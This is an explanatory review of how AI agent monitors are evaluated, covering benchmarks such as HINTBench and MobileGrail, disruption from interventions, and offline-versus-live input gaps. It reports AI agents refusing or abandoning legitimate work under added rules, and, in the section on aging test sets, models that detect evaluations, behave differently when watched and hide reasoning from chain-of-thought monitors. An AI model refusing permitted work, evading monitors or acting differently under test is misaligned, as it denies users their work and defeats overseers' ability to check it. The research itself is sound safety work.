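Many benchmarks show the monitor a complete run, including everything that happened after the mistake. A monitor meant to prevent harm has to decide much earlier. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares the two situations for agents that go wrong without any attack, for example by sending private notes to the wrong contact. The runs average 24 steps.

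The main test used 400 risky runs and 136 safe ones, all synthetic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored best, with an average F1 of 80.3 out of 100 across the two labels. For a second test, the researchers cut each risky run off just after its first risky action and added 400 unfinished stretches of safe runs. GPT-5.5 scored best on this test, with 64.4, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was almost level with it.

The two scores aren't directly comparable, because three-quarters of the runs in the first test were risky but only half in the second. The published accuracy and F1 allow a fairer comparison. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 they imply:

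| | Complete runs | Unfinished runs |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 88% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 24% | 6.5% |
| Accuracy if half the runs were risky | 82% | 67% |

The model became much less likely to call a run unsafe and worse at distinguishing risky runs from safe ones. This is presumably in part because later steps often reveal an earlier mistake. A complete run can also contain up to three planted failures, whereas an unfinished one stops at the first.

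The models' ranking changed too, with Kimi-K2.5 leading ERNIE-5 by almost seven points on complete runs but trailing it by 0.3 on unfinished ones. A team that paid more for Kimi-K2.5 because of its lead would have gained nothing on the harder task. Wang, Hou and colleagues describe the second test as an offline stand-in for monitoring, since its verdicts never stopped or redirected an agent.

A model that can tell a run is unsafe may still be unable to identify where it went wrong. When the models had to name the risky steps, the best F1 was about 60, against about 90 for human evaluators, even though an answer within three steps counted as correct. That may be accurate enough for an investigator reading the record afterwards, but it isn't for a monitor that blocks individual actions, because a verdict three steps late may come after the money has been sent.

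Researchers can also make test cases easier by discarding those on which annotators disagree. For HINTBench, three annotators reviewed 1,147 candidate runs and voted on whether to keep each. The researchers discarded 331 runs on which the annotators disagreed, along with those that all three rejected. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes many borderline cases, which a monitor in use still has to classify.

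### Risk, violation and the time to intervene

A label can be reasonable and still record a different judgment from the one the monitor has to make. "Unsafe" might mean that a task looks risky, that a particular action is forbidden, or that it is time to step in. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) separates these meanings for agents that operate mobile phones.

In their example, a user asks an agent to send $30 to Daniel. At step 2, the agent finds Daniel's number in a chat. At step 6 it selects a recipient with a different number, and at step 7 it enters the amount. Tapping "Send" at step 8 only opens a confirmation screen. The money leaves at step 9, when the agent taps "Confirm".

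Step 9 is the violation. Zhang and colleagues call steps 6 to 9 the intervention window, which opens with the first action that the user's request can't explain. A block is justified at any point in the window and becomes essential at step 9. Before step 6, the agent has done nothing wrong, although sending money is always somewhat risky.

The labels in MobileRisk, an earlier benchmark for phone agents, mark where a risk begins. In one run, a user asks the agent to clear the phone's cache. The label falls on step 7, where the agent taps "Show all items", but nothing is deleted until the agent accepts a confirmation at step 28. In another run, the user wants to fake the phone's location. The label falls on a one-second wait after the agent opens an app, nine steps before the agent asks the app to apply the new location.

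Zhang and colleagues accept that these labels may be right under MobileRisk's definition. They become a problem when a developer uses them to decide when to block. MobileRisk's score depends on how far the monitor's flag is from the labelled step, and it penalises early and late flags equally. A monitor that stopped the deletion at step 28 would count as 21 steps late, while one that interrupted the agent for displaying a list would get full marks. A monitor could therefore improve its score by interrupting more harmless work, without preventing any more harm.

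OS-Sentinel, a monitor that looks for signs of risk, did worse than an ordinary prompt when Zhang and colleagues tested both on MobileVeto. This is their own set of 210 runs with violations, each paired with a harmless run in which the user had authorised the same operations. With the ordinary prompt, the underlying model, Kimi-K2.6, blocked 87% of violations and interrupted 8% of the harmless runs. Inside OS-Sentinel, the same model blocked 39% and interrupted 57%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the ordinary prompt included detailed rules for the apps and OS-Sentinel did not receive them. MobileVeto also applies the definitions that Zhang and colleagues prefer.

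Their own monitor, MobileGrail, predicts separately whether an action is a violation and whether to block it. To get reliable labels, they built a test environment of 32 apps that records what each action changes, so that the violation is the step at which the forbidden change occurs. They first trained small models to imitate the labels and explanations of a larger one, and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good decisions. For the decision to block, the rewards were:

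| When the monitor decides | Reward for blocking | Reward for allowing |
|---|---|---|
| At the action that commits the violation | +2 | −2 |
| Earlier in the intervention window | 0 | 0 |
| Outside the window | −1 | +1 |

The zeros allow the monitor to step in at different times, as long as it does so in time to stop the violation. On MobileVeto, a two-billion-parameter model blocked 64.5% of violations before training and 76.2% after. The share of violations it blocked before the window opened fell from 58.6% to 5.2%, and the share of harmless runs it interrupted fell from 75.7% to 15.7%.

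Zhang and colleagues then ran this monitor over a live agent on 110 tasks in which something on the phone tries to mislead it:

| Outcome | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 48 | 58 |
| Attack fully succeeded | 13 | 3 |
| Attack partly succeeded | 12 | 18 |
| Task failed for other reasons | 37 | 31 |

In this case, a monitor that had improved offline also helped in use. Partial attacks rose, but this is less worrying because an attack counts as partial if the monitor interrupts it before the final step. Full and partial attacks together fell from 25 to 21. The agent also finished ten more tasks, which suggests that the monitor's blocks rescued more runs than they disrupted.

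The live test compared MobileGrail with no monitor. It did not include a version trained on labels that mark only where a risk begins, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from MobileGrail's own labels. The offline results suggest that its labels probably contributed, since most of the change was in the number of needless blocks, a mistake that labels marking only the start of a risk encourage.

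### What the monitor gets to read

The transfer to Daniel also shows why the input matters. MobileGrail reads the current screen and at most three earlier steps, so at step 6 its input no longer includes the number the agent found at step 2. It therefore keeps a short written record of what the user has authorised and updates it at every step.

Zhang and colleagues tested the value of a record of authorisation on 35 pairs of identical actions, one authorised and the other not. To get a pair right, the monitor had to allow the authorised action and block the other. A version with the record got 22 pairs right, and a version without it got seven. If a benchmark supplies the full history but the live system supplies only the last few steps, the monitor in use lacks information that it may have relied on for its score.

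Inputs can also differ when the test and the live system are supposed to supply the same information. The clearest measurement comes from *Applying Deep Learning to Ads Conversion Prediction in Last-mile Delivery Marketplace* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model at DoorDash, a food delivery company, that predicts whether a customer who sees a restaurant's advert will place an order. The model's inputs, called features, include how often the customer has ordered from each restaurant.

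For offline tests, the team rebuilt the features from stored data. In use, the model received whatever values the live system had ready at that moment. When a new version performed worse in use than its offline score had promised, the team scored it on both kinds of input. All the results below are relative to the current model's AUROC on live inputs in September:

| Model | Month | Source of the inputs | Relative AUROC |
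|---|---|---|---|
| Current | September | Logged live | 0 |
| New | September | Logged live | −1.80% |
| New | September | Rebuilt offline | +2.45% |
| Current | June | Rebuilt offline | +0.77% |
| New | June | Rebuilt offline | +2.50% |

The same model in the same month was 4.25 percentage points better on rebuilt inputs than on live ones. The June and September results for rebuilt inputs were almost identical, so changes in customer behaviour were not the cause. The +2.45% overstates the improvement, because it compares the new model on rebuilt inputs with the current one on live inputs. The new model was about 1.7 points ahead in the June figures, which compare both models on rebuilt inputs, but 1.8 points behind on live inputs.

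In this case the model with the better offline score did worse in use, at least at ranking customers by how likely they were to order. This was partly because the current model had been trained on features logged live, faults included, while the new one had been trained on cleaner, rebuilt versions.

Li and colleagues found two faults in the live features. Some values were one or two days old because the system that computed them ran late. Others had expired but remained, because each update added and overwrote values but did not promptly delete expired ones. Suppose a feature counts a customer's orders at a restaurant over the past week. If the customer stops ordering, the next update may contain no entry for that restaurant, so the old count stays in place.

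To fix the first fault, the team gave the features in the training data the same delay as in the live system. For the features most prone to the second fault, it began recording the live values and training on those. This was slower, because a new feature has to run for a while before there is enough data to train on. The gap between offline and live AUROC fell from 4.3% to 0.76% in the latest version of the model.

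An AI monitor could have the same problems. Its benchmark might contain complete transcripts, while the live system cuts off long tool outputs, removes personal data or calls the monitor before the latest result has arrived. A team could use DoorDash's method here too, storing exactly what the monitor received in use, rebuilding the same cases the way the benchmark does, and comparing the verdicts. If the monitor always gives the same verdict on the same input, any difference must come from the inputs. The team would need labels only to find out which set of verdicts is better.

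### Test sets that age

A test set that is realistic when a team builds it can become less so with each new version of the agent. A replacement model makes different mistakes and writes about them differently. Its internal activations may change even when its behaviour hardly does, which is how a model update disrupted the cutoffs of the probes that Shire and Kim studied.

Monitors that read an agent's reasoning are especially exposed to this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers commonly have one advanced model review the actions and written reasoning of another. AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models before release. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well a model can solve problems without writing down its reasoning and how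 well it can control what its written reasoning contains, both of which affect whether this arrangement keeps working.

Better base models (models before any further training) were better at reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. The researchers call both properties imperfect proxies for how easily a monitor can follow a model, but they expect more capable models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening in AISI's own tests, some faster than they had expected.

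An invented example shows how this could reverse a choice between two monitors. Monitor A reads only the agent's actions and catches 70% of harmful runs. Monitor B also reads the agent's reasoning, and catches 90% of harmful runs in which the agent writes down what it is about to do and 40% of the others.

| Share of harmful runs with the plan written down | A's catch rate | B's catch rate |
|---|---|---|
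| 80%, in runs recorded from the old agent | 70% | 80% |
| 30%, in runs by the new agent | 70% | 55% |

B scores ten points higher than the other monitor on the recorded runs and 15 points lower on the new ones. Neither monitor has changed, and repeating the old test would still give B a score of 80%. The size of the shift is made up, and a real one could be much smaller, but a team would have to collect runs from the new agent to measure it.

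Fresh runs are a weaker remedy if the agent can detect that it is in a test. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a safety report published with the model in November 2026, which described more signs that the model detected when it was in an evaluation.

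A model that recognises a test may treat it as an exercise and behave differently, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Whether or not it intends to deceive, the team's test runs stop being representative of real use. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one real run in 1,000 but in only one in 10,000 when it recognises a test, and it recognises 80% of tests. The team will observe about 2.8 harmful runs per 10,000 tests, compared with ten per 10,000 runs in real use. It will underestimate the base rate by a factor of more than three, and may hire too few reviewers or set the cutoff too high.

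The measured catch rate can also be too high or too low. If the agent behaves well whenever it recognises a test, the harmful runs in the test set will come mainly from scenarios it mistook for real. These may be the most useful cases, but there will be few of them. Teams often add more by instructing a model to misbehave. A model following such an instruction may be more open about what it is doing than one that misbehaves without being told to, which would make the monitor look better than it is.

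Mills (2026) suggests in the Axios article *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting both safer and harder to monitor. If so, harmful runs would become rarer, so new examples for a test set would take longer to collect, and old examples would become a poorer guide to the harmful runs that remain. Little research exists on how quickly this happens. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as not yet well understood.

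OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and separately lists audits of current internal traffic. The recorded incidents let a team check that a new monitor still catches what an old one caught. Current traffic contains the latest agent's behaviour in real work and the inputs that the live system supplies, although a deployed monitor may already have changed how the agent behaves.

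Updating the test set makes scores harder to compare over time. If a new monitor scores 75% on this year's cases and the old one scored 80% on last year's, the new monitor may be worse or the cases may be harder. Running both monitors on both sets distinguishes these explanations. It also shows whether the new monitor's advantage, if it has one, is growing or shrinking as the agent changes.

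## How interrupting an agent can break work that was going well

Even when a team tests a monitor on current cases with the right labels and inputs, the agent may do worse once the monitor starts interrupting it. Some interruptions rescue runs that would have failed, but others cause failures in runs that would have succeeded, because the agent drops a correct answer or uses up its remaining steps. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) counted both effects for a monitor that scored very well offline, and found that it lowered one agent's success rate from 64% to about 38%.

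### Recoveries, disruptions and the break-even point

Suppose a team runs an agent on the same tasks twice, once alone and once with the monitor intervening. Let p be the share of runs that fail without the monitor. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that succeed with it. The disruption rate d is the share of the unaided successes that fail with it. The monitor adds p·r to the success rate and takes away (1 − p)·d, so

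change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

The two terms are equal when

p = d / (r + d),

which is the break-even failure rate. The monitor raises success only if the agent fails more often than this. If interruptions break good runs twice as often as they rescue bad ones, for instance, the agent has to fail more than two-thirds of the time before the monitor helps.

Vasudev and colleagues ran a pilot on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out chores. Without the monitor, the agent failed 89% of the time (p = 0.89). Interruptions rescued 12% of the runs that would have failed (r = 0.12) and ruined 56% of those that would have succeeded (d = 0.56). At these rates, interrupting helps only if the agent fails more than 0.56/0.68, or about 82%, of the time, which this agent did. The expected gain in success rate is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage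 points, and it is positive only because so few runs would have succeeded without the monitor. If a better agent failed only half the time and r and d stayed the same, the same monitor would lower its success rate by 22 percentage points.

### One critic and three agents

The monitor, which Vasudev and colleagues call a critic, was a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it on 7,636 steps from recorded runs, each labelled by whether the run eventually succeeded. Its AUROC was 0.94 on 1,372 held-out samples, though these came from only 21 tasks.

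When the critic put the probability of failure above 0.6, the system intervened in one of two ways. A rollback undid the agent's latest action and let it try again. An append let the action stand but added a warning that it might lead to failure. The team tried each method with the critic's raw scores and with recalibrated ones, for four variants in all. An agent could take up to 15 actions per run, and the critic could intervene up to three times.

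They tested agents built on three models. Besides ALFWorld, the tasks came from HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success without the critic | Success with the critic, worst to best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% |
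| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9% to 14.5% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% to 31.1% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2% to 16.7% |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% |

On HotPotQA and GAIA, no variant beat the agent working alone. MiniMax-M2.1's losses are far too large to be due to chance. The evidence of benefit on ALFWorld is much weaker. The best result was a gain of 2.8 points for Qwen-3-8B, with a p-value of 0.014. If that p-value isn't already corrected for testing four variants, the correction raises it to about 0.056.

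### How good runs went wrong

In every case where the critic broke a good run, the unaided agent would have succeeded within its first two steps. One HotPotQA question asks for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners. Working alone, the agent immediately gave the right answer, "gweilo". After three interventions from the critic, its reasoning became less certain and it answered in Chinese characters, which counted as wrong.

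Interventions also led to more interventions. An agent that had lost confidence in its answer would start a search, the critic would flag the search, and the agent would try something else. This continued until the agent ran out of steps. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax-M2.1's runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. A larger step budget might have prevented some of these failures.

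The critic's AUROC is a poor guide to how often it interrupted. In one pass over the 100 HotPotQA questions, it intervened at least three times on 78 of them. Qwen-3-8B fails only 42 of the 100 when working alone, so the critic must have interrupted at least 36 of the 58 runs that would have succeeded. A critic can have an AUROC of 0.94 on recorded steps and a false-alarm rate above 60% on whole runs, because one false alarm at any step is enough to interrupt a run.

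Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. With thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9, Qwen-3-8B's success rate on HotPotQA ranged from 43% to 54%, below the 57% it reached alone. The best threshold was 0.7, but the results rise and fall without a clear pattern. Each seems to come from a single pass over 100 questions, so chance could account for much of the variation.

Vasudev and colleagues also compared the critic with equally frequent interruptions at random moments. The success rate was 49% with random interruptions and 51% with the critic, so they concluded that most of the harm comes from interrupting at all. Their main results weaken that conclusion, because the same critic with the same settings averaged 54.7% there over three passes. Using that average, random interruptions lowered success by eight points and the critic lowered it by 2.3, so the critic's timing avoided about 70% of the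 harm.

They advise leaving the agent alone for its first two steps, which recovered two or three points. That may not suit every task. When they allowed interventions only late in ALFWorld runs, Qwen-3-8B did no better with appended warnings than without any intervention, and slightly worse with rollbacks.

### Would a more accurate critic have done better?

Vasudev and colleagues consider the critic's accuracy less important than how well the agent copes with correction. Their experiments can't settle this because, like the live tests of OSGuard and MobileGrail, they compare having a critic with having none. They also trained critics with 14 billion parameters but scored them only offline, where none did better than the small one. The small critic was also least accurate on the agent it harmed most, MiniMax-M2.1, with an AUROC of 0.90 compared with 0.97 for GLM-4.7 and 0.98 for Qwen-3-8B.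 Accuracy may therefore explain part of the difference between the agents.

Their own estimate of a perfect critic suggests that accuracy matters a good deal. Such a critic intervenes only in runs that would otherwise fail, so d is zero and the gain is p·r.

| Agent on HotPotQA | Alone | With the real critic (calibrated rollback) | With a perfect critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 64.7% |
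| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 68.7% | 75.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | about 38% | 68.0% |

Vasudev and colleagues stress that the perfect critic adds only four to eight points to the score of the agent working alone. Its advantage over the real critic is larger, at six to 30 points. For MiniMax-M2.1, perfect prediction would turn a loss of about 26 points into a gain of four. A better critic could therefore prevent a great deal of harm, even if it could never improve much on the agent working alone.

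The effect of accuracy is easier to see by splitting r and d into two parts each. Let c be the share of failing runs that the monitor interrupts, and f the share of successful runs that it interrupts. Let ρ be the chance that an interruption rescues a failing run, and δ the chance that it breaks a good one. Then r = cρ and d = fδ, apart from chance variation, and

change in success = p·c·ρ − (1 − p)·f·δ.

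A monitor that catches more failing runs without interrupting more good ones can't do worse, as long as ρ and δ stay the same. But a higher score often comes with more interruptions of both kinds. Here is an invented example in which 30% of runs fail, an interruption rescues 20% of the failing runs it reaches, and it breaks 40% of the good ones:

| Monitor | Failing runs interrupted | Good runs interrupted | Gain from rescues | Loss from disruptions | Net change |
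|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 5% | 3.6 points | 1.4 points | +2.2 points |
| B | 90% | 20% | 5.4 points | 5.6 points | −0.2 points |

If straight lines join each monitor's point to the corners of the ROC plot, A has an AUROC of 0.78 and B has an AUROC of 0.85. Yet A helps the agent, while B is slightly worse than having no monitor. With these values of ρ and δ, a monitor that interrupts one more percentage point of good runs must also interrupt at least 4.7 more points of failing runs to make up for the harm, but moving from A to B adds only two points of failing runs for each extra point of good runs.

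*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that the timing of an intervention can decide whether it helps. The paper describes a system that looks for invalid actions, loops and unsupported reasoning, then gives the agent advice drawn from earlier recoveries. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the system raised the agent's average reward from 0.170 to 0.468. When the researchers removed only the check on whether the agent needed help, the reward fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 the agent earned alone. The same happened on AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday apps. These experiments compare having a check with having none, so they don't show what a slightly better check would add.

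Ji and colleagues also copied 200 runs at the moment the system was about to offer advice, and continued each run both with and without the advice. The advised copy scored better in 74 cases, worse in 25 and the same in 101. Even a fairly selective system's advice was therefore followed by a worse score in one case out of eight, though some of those differences are probably due to chance.

A monitor can also be right about an error and still have no reason to interrupt. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors by agents working on websites and desktop computers. The agents fixed 725 of them without help, typically within two or three steps. A monitor that flagged every error immediately would score perfectly on error detection, but about half of its interruptions would be unnecessary.

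Agents also differ in the share of their own errors they fix. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 46% of its errors and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 66%. If a team upgrades its agent and keeps its monitor, more of the monitor's correct flags may become needless interruptions. Duan and colleagues trained a model to predict which errors the agent would leave unfixed, and it found between 59% and 75% of them, depending on the agent. They didn't test whether acting on those predictions helps. Waiting for the agent to fix an error is also a poor policy when the error can't be undone, such as a payment to the wrong person.

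### How much a pilot of 50 tasks can tell

Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the monitor, estimating p, r and d, and deploying the monitor only if p is well above the break-even rate. The formula always fits the runs used to estimate it, because the change in success is by definition recoveries minus disruptions. It makes a prediction only when a team applies the estimates to new tasks, and the ALFWorld pilot is the study's only real test of such a prediction.

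The pilot's percentages fit 150 runs, with each of the 50 tasks run three times. The agent alone succeeded in 16 runs, and the critic broke nine of them. It rescued 16 of the other 134. The estimate of d therefore rests on 16 runs, which leaves a lot of uncertainty:

| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disruption rate d | 56% | 33% to 77% |
| Recovery rate r | 12% | 7% to 19% |
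| Change in success | +4.7 points | −1.8 to +11.2 points |

With r held at 12%, the break-even rate ranges from 0.74 to 0.87 across the interval for d. If r is also near the bottom of its range, the break-even rate passes 0.9 and the critic does harm. These intervals treat the 150 runs as independent, but the runs cover only 50 tasks, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

Qwen-3-8B succeeded alone in 5.8% of runs in the full evaluation, compared with 10.7% in the pilot. With the full evaluation's failure rate and the pilot's r and d, the formula predicts a gain of about eight points. Rollback did improve success, but by only 1.1 points with calibrated scores and 2.1 with raw ones.

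Agents also vary from run to run, which distorts r and d. On HotPotQA, picking the better of two unaided runs by Qwen-3-8B would raise its success rate from 57% to 68%. This implies that about 11% of tasks fail on the first run and succeed on the second, and about as many do the reverse. A critic that never intervened would therefore seem to recover 11/43, or 26%, of failures and disrupt 11/57, or 19%, of successes. The pass with 78 heavily interrupted tasks had seven recoveries and 11 disruptions, so many of these may be ordinary variation.

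The two kinds of chance reversal cancel out in the change in success, but not in the break-even rate. For the critic that never intervenes, the formula gives 0.19/(0.26 + 0.19), or 0.43, which is the agent's failure rate. A team can measure this effect by running the agent alone twice and counting how many outcomes change.

The study's pooled counts for HotPotQA and GAIA can't replace a pilot either. They show 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM-4.7, which would be a clear net gain, but its success rate didn't rise in any variant on either benchmark.

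A pilot of this size would still reveal a collapse like MiniMax-M2.1's, which would mean about 13 fewer completed tasks out of 50. Detecting a loss of two or three points requires a much larger trial.

### What the monitor tells the agent

The values of ρ and δ depend partly on the message that comes with an intervention. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced their standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen-3-8B's success rate with appended warnings rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. In *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026), specific feedback cut the rate of false blocks to 2.9%, less than a third of the rate with generic feedback.

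Disruption can be very rare when the monitor checks something definite. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) inspected each call to an external tool before it ran and told the agent what was wrong, for example that the call lacked a user ID. For an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5, this turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and lost only two of 429 successes. At those rates, the check would help any agent that fails more than about 2% of the time, which is almost any agent. Most of the team works for Vectara, which sells an agent platform. Ordinary variation between runs would normally cause more than two losses, so the count may include only successes that a block directly prevented.

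A correct alarm with a wrong explanation can also mislead an agent. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGUARD*, studied monitors for household robots, which judge whether an action is dangerous, classify the type of risk and describe the hazard. If an electric blender is standing in a sink that the robot is about to wipe, for example, the right response is to move the blender first. They gave the monitors' outputs to three models that choose a robot's actions, and compared each model's next action with the one human annotators had chosen:

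| Monitor's explanation | Next action matched the annotators' |
|---|---|
| Risk type and hazard both right | 90.4% |
| Only the risk type wrong | 78.5% |
| Only the hazard wrong | 58.6% |
| Both wrong | 28.4% |

Scenes in which the monitor misunderstood the hazard may also have been harder for the robot's own model, so the wrong explanation may not have caused the whole difference. But even the best monitor correctly identified the hazard in only about 36% of cases. AUROC measures only the alarm, so a monitor could score well and still lead the agent to fix the wrong problem.

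Choi and colleagues ran this test only at steps that were actually dangerous, so it doesn't show how a robot responds to a false alarm. That matters because false alarms were frequent in a separate test on single scenes, where Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 83.3% of the harmless scenes to be risky.

### When a lower success rate is worth accepting

Vasudev and colleagues measured whether agents finished their tasks. Many monitors exist to prevent harm, and an agent can do damage while completing its task. A monitor that lowers the success rate may still be worth having if it prevents enough damage.

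To include this, let V be the value of a completed task and H the cost of a harmful run. Let π be the base rate, which here is the share of runs that would be harmful without the monitor. The monitor prevents a share a of those, and its interruptions cause harm in a share b of the others, for example by stopping an agent halfway through moving files. The net benefit per run is

V·[p·r − (1 − p)·d] + H·[π·a − (1 − π)·b].

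Suppose ten of an agent's 10,000 runs would be harmful. A monitor prevents eight of the ten and causes no harm itself, but it lowers the success rate by three points, or 300 tasks. The monitor is worth having if one harmful run is worse than losing 37.5 completed tasks. That is easily true if the harm is deleting a customer's records, and probably false if it is a badly formatted file. If only one run in 10,000 were harmful and the monitor still prevented 80% of harmful runs, one harmful run would have to be worse than losing 375 tasks. If someone can rerun a lost task, the loss is only the delay and the second attempt.

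Dai and Wang (2026), in *AGENTGUARD*, measured both sides of this trade-off for coding agents. Their system, AgentGuard, gives the agent 15 written rules before it acts, and doesn't score its actions or interrupt it. Dai and Wang derived the rules from 461 recorded failures. One rule forbids weakening a failed test unless the task calls for changing it. They ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 new tasks, three times with the rules and three times without. Every task contained one step designed to provoke misbehaviour.

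| Outcome | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| All legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work needlessly refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |
| Everything right: no abnormal action, planted problem handled, work done | 21.7% | 35.0% |

Whether the rules helped depends on what counts as success. The share of runs in which the agent got everything right rose by 13 percentage points, but the share in which it finished all the legitimate work fell by seven. That fall could be due to chance.

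Three reviewers also judged how the rules had affected each of the 300 runs that used them:

| Effect of the rules | Runs |
|---|---|
| Safer, no work lost | 100 |
| Safer, but some work lost | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Work lost, no change in safety | 25 |
| Less safe, no work lost | 6 |
| Less safe, and some work lost | 1 |

Dai and Wang report 129 safety gains, 32 adverse effects (the last three rows) and 55 runs that lost legitimate work. Of the 55 runs that lost work, 29 are also counted as safety gains and 26 (25 plus 1) as adverse effects. In total, 61 runs lost work, had an adverse effect, or both, nearly twice the number labelled adverse. The reviewers could see which runs had used the rules, which may have influenced their judgments.

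On these tasks, the rules prevented about six abnormal runs for each run whose legitimate work went unfinished. The rules are therefore worthwhile if an abnormal run is at least a sixth as bad as an unfinished one. But every task contained a trap. If only one task in 100 did, and the rules left just as much work unfinished, an abnormal run would have to be about 17 times as bad as an unfinished one. The rules would probably leave less work unfinished on ordinary tasks, where fewer of them apply, but Dai and Wang didn't test any ordinary tasks.

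### Choosing among finished runs

A team can also use a monitor without interrupting anything. It runs the agent twice, lets both runs finish and has the monitor choose between them. If the agent succeeds in a share s of runs, the two runs have different outcomes on a share k of tasks, and the monitor picks the better one with probability a, the success rate becomes

s + k·(a − ½).

When a monitor chooses between two finished runs, choosing at random leaves the success rate unchanged, and any skill above chance raises it. The agent doesn't have to fail more often than some break-even rate for the monitor to help, because the monitor can't break a run that has already finished. Choosing more accurately always does more good, whereas greater accuracy doesn't always make a monitor that interrupts the agent more helpful.

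Vasudev and colleagues estimate that if a critic always chose the better of two runs, success rates on HotPotQA would be 68% for Qwen-3-8B, 77% for GLM-4.7 and 75% for MiniMax-M2.1, all higher than with a perfect interrupting critic. When the two runs had different outcomes, their real critic chose correctly on seven of 11 tasks for GLM-4.7 and two of eight for Qwen-3-8B, which are too few tasks to show any skill. A critic can have a high AUROC because it is good at telling easy tasks from hard ones, yet be unable to tell which of two attempts at the same task succeeded.

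Running everything twice also takes twice the compute, and it works only if the rejected run has no lasting effects. That is easy to ensure when the agent is answering questions or writing code in an isolated copy of a project. But an agent that sends emails or payments has already acted by the time the monitor compares the runs, and it could make the same payment twice.

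## When other components and reviewers have adapted to the old monitor

Other parts of a system besides the agent adapt to its monitor. A second monitor may check the same actions, a program may combine several scores into one decision, and people may read whatever the monitors flag. Engineers tune these other parts to the current monitor, and reviewers learn which of its flags deserve attention. A higher-scoring replacement may not suit those settings and habits, so the whole system can catch less than before.

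### Self-defeating improvements

*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from a program that writes captions for pictures. One component lists the objects it detects, another turns the list into possible sentences, and a third picks the best sentence. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the list wrongly included a computer. Removing that word made the caption worse, because the language component gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a sentence about a person instead.

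Nobody had retrained the later components in that case, and retraining might have fixed the fault. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem that can persist after retraining. In a system where upstream models pass their outputs to downstream ones, it calls replacing an upstream model a self-defeating improvement if the new version does better on its own test but at least one downstream model does worse, even after being retrained on the new outputs.

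To explain how this can happen, they split the downstream model's error into three parts. Let L be a model's expected loss, meaning its average error on new cases. Call the downstream model that training actually produces w, the best model of the same type w_H, the best model of any type that uses the upstream output w†, and the best possible model w*. Then

L(w) − L(w*) = [L(w†) − L(w*)] + [L(w_H) − L(w†)] + [L(w) − L(w_H)].

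A better upstream model can increase any of the three terms on the right:

| Term | Where the error comes from | How an upstream improvement can raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream error, L(w†) − L(w*) | The upstream output lacks information that the downstream task needs | A model gets better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike, which ruins a classifier of dog breeds |
| Downstream approximation error, L(w_H) − L(w†) | The downstream model is of too simple a type | The new outputs are more accurate, but only a curve separates the classes and the model can draw only straight lines |
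| Downstream estimation error, L(w) − L(w_H) | Training data are limited or training is imperfect | The best boundary becomes more complicated, and the old number of examples is too small to find it |

Retraining can't reduce the upstream error, because the information is missing from the input. More data can reduce the estimation error, and a more flexible model can reduce the approximation error. So a team whose system gets worse after an upgrade needs to know which error has grown before it chooses a remedy.

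### Better distance estimates, worse detection

Wu and colleagues produced self-defeating improvements in a system like one a self-driving car might use. Two side-by-side cameras take a left and a right image. An upstream model estimates each point's disparity, which is how far the point shifts between the two images. The system converts disparity into depth, and downstream models use the depth to detect cars and pedestrians.

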